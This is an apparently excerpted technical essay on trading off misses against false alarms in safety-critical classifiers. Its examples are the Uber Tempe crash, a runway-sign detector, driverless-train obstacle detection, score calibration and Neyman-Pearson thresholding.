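A car that brakes hard for a shadow can be hit from behind. Suppose that one needless hard stop in 10,000 injures someone, and that a missed obstacle injures someone half the time. A miss is then 5,000 times as likely to injure someone as a needless stop. If a more sensitive setting adds more than 5,000 needless stops for each extra obstacle it catches, it causes more injuries than it prevents.

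Designers who worry about this can make the system wait before it acts. Uber did so in its self-driving test cars. One of them struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

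| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and no predicted path crossed the car's |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The software placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
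| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The software predicted a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and a gradual slowdown began |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". The software held back emergency braking during that second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The software did not alert the operator when the wait began.

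Even after the wait, the software would brake at its limit of 7 m/s² only if that could avoid the collision. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the wait's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Steady braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph on impact. Both restrictions protected against false alarms, and removing only the wait would have made little difference.

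Most of the lost time came earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between the sensors detecting the pedestrian and the software recognising an emergency. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history, so it repeatedly failed to recognise that she was crossing the road. The system would have passed a test that only counted detected objects, because it detected her continuously. But the label that mattered for braking was "on a collision course", and the system failed to apply it to her until 1.2 seconds before impact.

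The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The harm from a miss also depends on the operator. Uber could treat a late reaction by the software as a minor error only because it expected a person to brake instead. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake, but this operator was looking down until about a second before impact, which made a miss far more dangerous than Uber had assumed in its design.

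Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history and braked to reduce the severity of a crash. The company told investigators that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). That is Uber's own figure for a crash it had already studied, and it doesn't show how often the new version brakes unnecessarily.

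### Alarms that people stop answering

Too many false alarms can make the person receiving them slower to respond or less willing to respond at all, an effect called alarm fatigue. The simple cost matrix leaves this out because it gives every false alarm the same cost, no matter how many came before.

The hypothetical detector from the cost table illustrates the effect at a prevalence of one in 1,000. At 99% sensitivity, it raises 990 real alarms per million cases, about one in eleven of all its alarms. At 90% sensitivity, it raises 900 real alarms and 999 false ones, so nearly half are real. If drivers responded to 95% of alarms when about half are real, but only 80% when one in eleven is, they would act on 855 dangers at the less sensitive setting and 792 at the more sensitive one. The more sensitive setting would therefore protect fewer people, even though it misses fewer dangers in testing.

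The response rates here are invented, and the conclusion would reverse if drivers responded to 90% of the alarms at the sensitive setting. A developer therefore needs to measure how people respond at the false-alarm rate they will actually experience. Counting only the annoyance or delay understates the harm of false alarms, because they can also lead people to ignore real alarms later.

### One ratio for all cases?

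Two misses by the same classifier can have very different consequences. A train moving at walking pace may still stop in time after failing to detect a person, but a train at full speed won't.

Elkan handles such differences by letting the costs depend on the case, as in credit card fraud. In his example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. Under the expected-cost rule, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is at least about 15%, and a $10,000 transaction if it is at least about 2%.

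Machines can do the same with any information available at the moment of decision. A train can use a lower threshold when it is moving fast. Uber's test car had rear-facing radar and cameras, so in principle it could have used a lower threshold, or a shorter wait, when no one was close behind. The defibrillator goals are a coarser version of this, with different limits for different rhythms.

Weighing the two errors is harder when the system can't observe how severe a miss would be. A camera at a level crossing may detect a bus without revealing whether anyone is inside. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001), Elkan presents work with Zadrozny in which a program learns to estimate each case's costs as well as its probabilities. In a safety function, that would add a second learned component whose errors someone would have to justify. Using the average severity avoids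 the extra component, but it makes a classifier that mostly misses the worst cases look better than it is. Developers should at least report misses separately for each severity class.

### Pricing errors or capping them

Many people object to comparing errors by expected cost, arguing that no number of delayed trains is equivalent to a death and that nobody can estimate the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. Expected cost also treats one accident with a hundred deaths the same as a hundred accidents with one death each, although the public and many regulators do not.

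Part of this objection is weaker than it seems, because any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody sets one. A threshold t on a calibrated probability implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A default threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two as equally bad, which hardly anyone would defend when a miss means failing to detect a person on a railway track. The ratio also often doesn't need to be exact. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the 99% setting in the cost table does the least expected harm of the three for any ratio between about 100 and 10,000, so two engineers whose ratios differed by a factor of 50 could still choose the same setting.

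The objection about catastrophes is stronger, because if estimates of the worst outcome differ by a factor of a million, the thresholds will differ by about as much.

The usual reply is to cap the miss rate instead of pricing it. The safety assessment sets the highest acceptable false-negative rate, and the developer then minimises false alarms under that cap. In symbols:

minimise the false-alarm rate, subject to false-negative rate ≤ α

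If α is 1%, the developer of the hypothetical detector chooses the 99% setting, but if α is 0.5%, only the 99.9% setting qualifies, and false alarms rise tenfold. Choosing a setting this way fits how safety engineers already work, since they state their targets as tolerable failure probabilities.

Capping the miss rate still means accepting some number of false alarms for each miss prevented, even though nobody has stated that number. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, moving from the 99% setting to the 99.9% setting prevents nine misses per million cases and adds 89,910 false alarms, or about 10,000 for each miss prevented. At one in 100,000, the same change adds about a million false alarms for each miss prevented. Someone should calculate this figure before accepting the cap, especially if false alarms can injure people.

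Where false alarms can also cause serious harm, their rate needs its own cap alongside the cap on misses, as in defibrillators. Cost minimisation always gives a best setting, however poor the classifier, but the classifier's ROC curve may have no point that meets both caps. The developer then has to improve the classifier, give it a less demanding role or leave it out.

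## How many misses can the system tolerate?

Safety engineers set the cap on misses by starting from an accident rate that regulators and operators will accept and working backwards through the system to the classifier.

### From an accident rate to the classifier's share

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and rate the severity of the worst credible effect.

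In civil aviation, the more severe a failure's effects, the less often it is allowed to happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B* distinguishes four classes of failure that affect safety. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's work. A major one reduces the margins significantly, a hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and a catastrophic one kills at least two, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites European rules for vertical take-off aircraft that allow a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours but, in the "enhanced" category, a catastrophic failure only once in a billion.

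The engineers then draw a fault tree, with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities add up (approximately, when they are small). If several causes must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent. The engineers divide the permitted probability of the top event among the causes, including the classifier's misses.

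In the 61508 Association's example, the pressure function's total failure probability must stay below 0.01 to reach SIL 2. The logic and valves account for about 0.00105, which leaves just under 0.009 for detection. Halving the valves' failure probability would add only 0.0005 to the detector's share, so better valves would hardly be worth buying to compensate for a weak classifier.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) recommends trying different failure probabilities for the components until the risk at the top of the tree is tolerable. The probability assigned to the learned component then becomes its target. Developers may have to retrain the model several times to reach it, or improve other components so that the model can be allowed a higher failure probability.

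If the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, engineers divide it by the demand rate, which is how often a danger occurs, to get the fraction of dangers the detector may miss. For example, if the function may fail dangerously 10⁻⁷ times per hour and a danger occurs once in 100 hours, the detector may miss one danger in 100,000. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses the same two quantities to set a target for a learned distance measurement.

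### The runway-sign detector in full

Pai's detector of "No Entry" signs is the most complete published example of this derivation for a learned classifier. Pai takes the targets from an earlier analysis of the braking aid, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

The aid warns pilots who are about to taxi into a closed area. Pilots have to look out for the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Possible causes include faults in the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures and classifier errors. The classifier is allotted a tenth of the limit, which comes to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for an assumed four-hour flight. An aircraft passes two of these signs per flight on average, so this is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this last limit per taxi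 operation, but the calculation applies it to each encounter with a sign.

The detector has to work quickly because the aircraft needs room to stop. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of about 15.4 metres per second, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a detection distance of at most 85 metres. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres for detection, or 1.2 seconds at top speed, so a detector that needs 12 images has to process about ten per second.

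Since the system needs 6 detections in 12 images to confirm a sign, it fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

probability of missing the sign = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the missed ones. At p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight or more add only 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The probability reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124.

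A recall of 90% per image can be enough, because the network misses an average of 1.2 images per approach and the system fails only after seven misses. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% and leaves the gap between 10% and 12.4% as a margin, since developers can only estimate that rate from a finite test set.

The allowed miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. If the software needed only five detections, p could rise to about 17%, and if it needed seven, p would have to fall to about 8%. But requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for false detections to trigger a false warning. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%, which they calculated with the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial. The binomial formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000 for that rule and miss rate, twice Pai's limit.

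Pai also limits the share of images missed in a single approach to 0.187, the average plus one standard deviation. The purpose of this limit is unclear. Read strictly, it allows two misses in twelve images, while the confirmation rule allows six. If each image independently has a 10% chance of being missed, about one approach in nine would break the limit, even though the system would confirm the sign in almost all of those approaches.

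### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

These results all assume that misses are independent. The table shows what happens when misses cluster. Every detector in it misses 10% of images overall, so they all have the same recall.

| How the misses are distributed | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% in every image, independently | 0.00005 | A quarter of it |
| 20% of images for the half of signs in poor light, none for the others | 0.002 | 10 times |
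| Every image for 1% of signs, 9.1% of images for the others | 0.01 | 50 times |
| Half of the images for one sign in five, none for the others | 0.077 | Nearly 400 times |
| Every image for one sign in ten, none for the others | 0.1 | 500 times |

The second row is probably the most worrying, because it involves only mild, plausible clustering. In any given lighting, misses are still independent from one image to the next, but the system misses ten times as many signs as allowed.

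Signs that the network always misses leave even less room. If it misses the remaining signs independently in 10% of images, the share s of signs that it always misses must satisfy

s + (1 − s) × 0.00005 ≤ 0.0002

so s can be at most about 1.5 in 10,000. A dirty or unusual sign that makes up a larger share of encounters would break the limit by itself. If every miss were all-or-nothing, the network would need a recall of 99.98% per image, and the confirmation rule would contribute nothing.

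The formula can greatly overstate the benefit of a faster camera. If the camera took 24 images in the same 1.2 seconds and the system required at least 12 detections, the calculated chance of missing a sign would fall from 5 in 100,000 to less than one in ten million. But the extra images would show the same sign in the same light, so a classifier that missed the sign in the original images would probably miss it in the extra ones too.

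Research on object detectors suggests that both isolated and clustered misses occur. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, study objects that a network misses in a few video frames and detects correctly in all the others. A confirmation rule handles these misses well. But *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection is correlated over time, because it depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) cites an earlier evaluation by the same team, in which a state-of-the-art pedestrian detector tended to make several misdetections within safety-critical sequences. These studies don't establish how strongly a runway-sign detector's misses would cluster,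 so developers would have to measure that on real approaches.

Car developers can state the limit as a run of misses. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. Its tracking software keeps a record of objects between images but loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent, a detector that missed half of all images would have only a 6-in-100,000 chance of missing a particular run of fourteen images, but that figure would not justify using it. It is more useful to drive towards stopped cars and record the longest run of misses in each approach.

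### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai accepts that successive images are correlated, so the conditions for the binomial formula do not hold. He replies that the formula is for specifying requirements, not verifying them. Developers would still have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated images.

This works for the requirement on whole signs. Suppose that testers take the detector past thousands of signs and count how many it fails to confirm. All-or-nothing misses would soon show up as a failure rate of one in ten, no matter which formula the developers had used beforehand. (How many signs the testers need is a question of sample size.)

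It works much less well for the per-image requirement. Pai writes that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", but the per-image figure does so only if misses are independent. Every detector in the table has the required recall of 90%, and all except the first exceed the limit on missed signs. Pai also calls random behaviour the tolerable worst case, arguing that it lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. But a detector whose misses cluster can do much worse than a random one with the same recall.

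The requirement isn't strictly necessary either. A detector might miss each sign in the first five of twelve images, while the sign is still small and far away, and detect it in the other seven. It would then confirm every sign with a recall of only 58%.

The 90% figure is therefore best treated as a goal for training the network. Reaching it on a shuffled set of single images should not count as evidence that the system meets its safety target. To show that, the developer needs the miss rate for each sign, preferably also broken down by light, weather and type of sign, so that persistent misses are visible.

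### What else the calculation leaves out

For simplicity, Pai also assumes that the camera works and is correctly calibrated, that no data are corrupted in transit, and that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign. The last assumption is unlikely to hold at an airport, which has many other signs. Pai says that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false positives and misclassifications in single images.

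False confirmations also count against the budget. The fault tree groups them with missed signs into a single event, a malfunction of the classifier, but the calculation gives that event's whole allowance to misses. If half of the allowance went to false confirmations, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only slightly, from 12.4% to about 11%. The developer would also have to show, however, that false confirmations stayed within their half.

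The analysis also omits robustness, the network's ability to give the right answer when an image is disturbed, for example by noise or blur. As future work, Pai proposes splitting the permitted error rate between disturbed images and ordinary new ones. If disturbed images used up 4 of the 12.4 percentage points, the network could miss only 8.4% through ordinary errors.

### When the hazard is severe

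The limit of 2 in 10,000 is mild because a pilot is watching. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) considers a similar detector in three roles and assigns each an assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. A detector that only shows signs to the pilot needs level D, the lowest of the four levels that apply to failures with a safety effect. One that can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking in a hazardous situation needs level C, and one that supports fully autonomous taxiing needs level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* (Schumann) pairs level D with minor failures, C with major, B with hazardous and A with catastrophic ones.

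More severe failure classes also have stricter numerical limits. An encyclopedia article on the FAA circular, *AC 25.1309-1*, gives limits of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. The next table repeats Pai's calculation with these limits and keeps everything else the same, including the classifier's share of the budget.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Limit per sign | Permitted miss rate per image, if independent |
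| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | About 6% |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1.6% |

The limit per sign becomes a million times stricter from the first row to the last, but the permitted miss rate per image falls only by a factor of eight. The formula's result that a recall of 98.4% is enough to guard against a catastrophe is not credible. The share of signs that the network always misses would also have to stay below 2 in ten billion, and no test of single images could show that. The result depends more on the independence assumption as the hazard becomes more severe.

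A severe hazard also restricts which designs are permitted. The FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and it counts any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent as a single failure. Twelve misses of the same sign by the same network seem to fit that definition. If so, a single camera and network could not be the only protection against a catastrophic outcome, even with a very low measured miss rate.

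A design for such a hazard is quite different. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, describe a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They class its failure as catastrophic whether or not a person can override the autopilot, whereas the presence of a pilot made the missing sign warning a minor failure. Their design has three cameras, each with its own neural network.

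### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

A freight train with no driver to look for obstacles needs a detector that meets a much stricter target. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, allow the detector to wrongly report a clear track at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a rate associated with SIL 3. They justify this rate on the grounds that fewer people are at risk than in a collision with a passenger train. They wrote when the railway standards had no official figure for driverless trains, and they expected any later figure to be no stricter.

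They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice a day. Dividing the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour by 2/24 events per hour gives a limit of about 1.2 misses per million events. They conclude from published results that every current image-processing channel misses at least 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their main calculation. At that rate, one channel would miss about 33,000 times as many obstacles as the target permits.

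Their design closes the gap with more channels:

- A module contains two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Its miss probability is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- At two events a day, one module fails dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own inputs.) This is still more than 1,000 times the target.
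- With three modules, the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. The calculated rate is 2/24 × 0.0016³, or 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times better than the target.

The last result holds only if all six channels miss obstacles independently of one another.

Whereas Pai multiplies miss rates across time, Gleirscher and colleagues multiply them across channels. They don't count a train's many successive images of the same obstacle as extra chances to detect it, in effect assuming that a channel detects the obstacle in every image or in none. If a single channel with a 4% miss rate used Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 images, the binomial formula would give about one missed obstacle in nine million. That one camera would beat the target by a factor of eleven, and the other five channels would be unnecessary. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that a single learned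 channel cannot meet the target, which is the safer view until someone measures how misses cluster in time.

The allowed miss rate per obstacle also depends on how often obstacles appear. If the train met one a year instead of two a day, it could miss about 9 in 10,000 and still meet the hourly limit, roughly 700 times as many as before. A single module's miss rate would then still be too high, but by less than a factor of two. An operator who wants to use a simpler detector therefore has to show that obstacles are that rare on the line, and recheck that figure if a fence comes down or a new footpath opens.

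Like Pai's calculation, the railway model covers only cases in which something is wrong. It leaves out trips on clear track, so it gives no rate of needless stops. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so each added channel adds false alarms. If each channel independently raised one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the train would stop needlessly about six times in that period. An operator would also need to know the rate of needless stops before choosing the design.

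## Where should the decision threshold be set, and can the scores be trusted?

If engineers know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, they can calculate the threshold as a probability. For example, the threshold is about 0.001 when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad. This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 1 in 1,000 cases scored 0.001 is dangerous. If the engineers have a limit on the miss rate instead, they can set the threshold from the scores of known dangerous cases, and only the order of the scores matters.

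### What calibration means

A danger detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s,

P(danger | score = s) = s

If a detector's scores are calibrated, about 10 of every 10,000 cases scored 0.001 should be dangerous. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration for whichever label the model picks, so that out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. If a detector scores a case 0.0005 and labels it "clear", its confidence in that label is 0.9995.

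A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily good at detection. If it gave every case the same score, equal to the prevalence, it would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. Conversely, a model that gave every dangerous case 0.0002 and every harmless case 0.0001 would separate the two classes perfectly, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

No finite test can check every possible score, so testers sort the cases into bins of similar scores. A reliability diagram plots the share of dangerous cases in each bin against the bin's average score, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues point out. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases:

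ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share of dangerous cases in bin m − average score in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls ECE the most common calibration measure in deep learning. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin.

### Errors near a very low threshold

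Both measures can look excellent even when the scores are badly wrong in the range that a safety decision depends on. Suppose the threshold is 0.001, a miss causes a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm causes a loss of 1. The system dismisses every case scored 0.0005. If those scores are right, each dismissal causes an average loss of 0.5 units, compared with about 1 for an alarm. But if 0.5% of those cases are dangerous, the average loss is 5 units per dismissal and still about 1 for an alarm.

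If the score is 0.0005 and the true probability is 0.005, the gap is less than half a percentage point. Even if every case were like this, the ECE would be only 0.45%, lower than all but one of the 19 uncorrected results that Guo and colleagues report. The maximum calibration error would be just as small, because it also measures differences. But the decision depends on the ratio, and the true probability is ten times the score.

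Wide bins can hide the error altogether. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so the lowest one runs from 0 to about 0.067 and contains cases on both sides of a 0.001 threshold. Take a million cases, all of which fall into that bin:

| Cases | Score | Dangers the scores imply | Real dangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900,000 | 0.0005 | 450 | 4,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 950 |
| Total | | 5,450 | 5,450 |

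The totals agree, so the ECE is exactly zero. Yet the system dismisses the first group and misses 4,500 of the 5,450 dangers.

Testers should therefore use narrow bins around the threshold and check the ratio of the real danger rate to the score in each bin. This takes a lot of data. If cases scored 0.0005 have a real danger rate of 0.0015, which is on the wrong side of the threshold, testers should expect 1.5 dangerous cases in 1,000 instead of 0.5, a difference too small to detect. In 20,000 cases, they should expect 30 instead of 10, which is usually enough to show that the score is wrong.

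### Rescaling the scores

Developers can correct miscalibrated scores after training, using labelled cases that the model was not trained on. Most neural networks first calculate a number z, the logit, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Three common corrections are:

- Platt scaling replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and fits the two numbers a and b to the held-out cases.
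- Temperature scaling uses σ(z/T), with a single fitted number T. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the original score rises. It can take any such shape, so it can correct one range of scores without changing the others.

Temperature scaling worked very well in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. It reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network that sorted small pictures into 100 categories from 16.53% to 1.26%. On the two-class task in their results, sorting film reviews by sentiment, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.65%. But an average gap of 1.65 percentage points is still more than 16 times a threshold of 0.001.

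Guo and colleagues also note that temperature scaling doesn't change the model's accuracy, because the most probable class stays the same. For a two-class detector, this is true only with a threshold of 0.5. If a train's braking threshold is about 0.001, an object with a score of 0.001 is a borderline case. Scaling with T = 2 raises that score to about 0.031, well above the threshold, so the train would brake. Anyone who uses a low threshold therefore has to treat rescaling as a change to the safety function.

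Each method has a different weakness at low scores. Temperature scaling fits one parameter to the whole range of scores, so common cases far from the threshold may determine the correction near it. Isotonic regression can adapt to the low scores, but if the lowest-scoring stretch of the held-out data contains no dangerous cases, it assigns that stretch a probability of exactly zero. New cases that score in that stretch then fall below any threshold above zero, however harmful a miss would be.

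Rescaling also can't make a weak detector better at telling dangers from harmless cases. Platt scaling (with a positive a) and temperature scaling keep all cases in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) likewise notes that temperature scaling redistributes probability but adds no information about the classes.

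### Are current models calibrated?

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were usually overconfident, while a five-layer design from 1998 was much better calibrated. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with some techniques that improved accuracy. Networks probably become overconfident because, once they label nearly all their training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising their confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

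That result no longer holds for many image models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of images, and that they stay better calibrated than older models when the images change. For a danger detector, underconfidence is usually less harmful than overconfidence. An underconfident model scores harmless scenes too high, which causes more false alarms, whereas an overconfident model gives dangerous scenes scores that are too close to zero.

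Newer language models have not all become better calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models trained to follow instructions answered more questions correctly than their base versions but were worse calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, several did worse than a calibrated guesser, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

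*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving each of 100 open mathematical conjectures. The estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures the model went on to resolve. A detector with scores like these would be unsafe with a threshold calculated from the harm of each kind of error, but might still work well with one based on how the scores rank cases.

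Answering questions is very different from detecting people on a track, so these figures provide little evidence about any particular detector. They do show that an accurate or recent model can't be assumed to be calibrated. Developers often don't check calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that language researchers regularly publish new models and benchmarks without a calibration score, even though calculating one requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgement for each example.

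A correction can also fail in conditions that differ from those it was fitted in. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and fitted the temperature on clear images. Under moderate simulated cloud, the expected calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

### Correcting for a changed prevalence

Developers often train on far more dangers than the classifier will meet in use, because a model that sees one danger per thousand examples learns slowly. Elkan's odds formula corrects the scores for this, and Bayes' rule shows why it works:

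odds of danger = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the observed input is among dangerous cases than among harmless ones. In balanced training data, the prevalence odds are 1, so a calibrated model's odds equal the likelihood ratio. In service, with one dangerous case in 1,000, the prevalence odds are 1/999.

| Score learned on balanced data | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger in service |
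| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.5 |

Even among cases with a raw score of 0.99, ten in eleven are negative. Correcting for prevalence means subtracting a constant from the logit, about 6.9 in this case. Platt scaling can make this correction through its intercept, b, if developers fit it to data with the same prevalence as in service. Temperature scaling can't, because it has no intercept.

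Balanced data also make calibration easier to check near the threshold. At the prevalence found in service, only one in 1,000 borderline cases is dangerous, so testers need tens of thousands of borderline cases to check calibration. In a balanced set, the same cases get a raw score of about 0.5, and half of them should be dangerous. Testers need only a few hundred cases to check whether that is roughly true.

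The formula assumes that only the proportions have changed, and that the dangers in the training set look like those in service. In *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, Scott and Nowak (2005) give the example of machine faults, which engineers often have to cause on purpose to collect data. A railway might similarly place dummies on a track in good weather. If dummies are easier to detect than people, the likelihood ratios are wrong, and knowing the true prevalence doesn't correct them.

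Setting the threshold also requires knowing the prevalence. On a line where one case in 100,000 is dangerous, a probability of 0.001 corresponds to a raw score of 0.99 instead of 0.5. A supplier who sells one detector to both railways would need a different threshold for each, and would have to change it whenever that railway's prevalence changed.

### Setting the threshold from known dangers

A cap on the miss rate avoids this problem because the miss rate is calculated only from dangerous cases. Scott and Nowak consider this the clearest advantage of Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one type of error and minimises the other. If we knew exactly how inputs are distributed in each class, the best rule under such a limit would be to threshold the likelihood ratio, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Scott and Nowak cap false alarms, but they note that the two classes can be switched,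 which would cap misses instead.

Developers have only a sample, so the obvious method is to pick the threshold at which the classifier misses no more than the permitted share of that sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%. In about half of them, the true error rate at the chosen threshold was above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better. An error rate measured on a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high, so when a threshold only just meets the limit on the sample, its true error rate has about an even chance of exceeding the limit.

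Their own method leaves a margin and calculates how large it has to be. For a cap on misses, it works as follows:

1. Choose the cap α on the miss rate and the acceptable chance δ that the true miss rate is above the cap. Here α is 1% and δ is 5%.
2. Set aside half of the dangerous examples at random. Train the model on the other half and on the harmless examples.
3. Score the n dangerous examples that were set aside, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
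4. For each rank r, calculate the chance that a threshold at the r-th lowest score breaks the cap:

   chance of breaking the cap = Σ C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = 0 to r − 1

5. Use the highest rank for which this chance is at most δ. Cases that score at or above that threshold are positive.

The formula is easiest to follow for the lowest rank, where the threshold is the lowest score among the held-out dangerous cases. This threshold misses more than 1% of all dangerous cases only if none of the held-out cases belongs to the 1% that the model scores lowest. The chance that n independent cases all fall outside that 1% is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. With 299 held-out dangerous cases, the threshold therefore keeps the miss rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence.

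With 200 positives, that chance is 13%, and no choice of rank can lower it to 5%. The developer must find more positives or accept a higher cap or lower confidence. In general, the method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) positives. For Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, that is about 15,000 signs.

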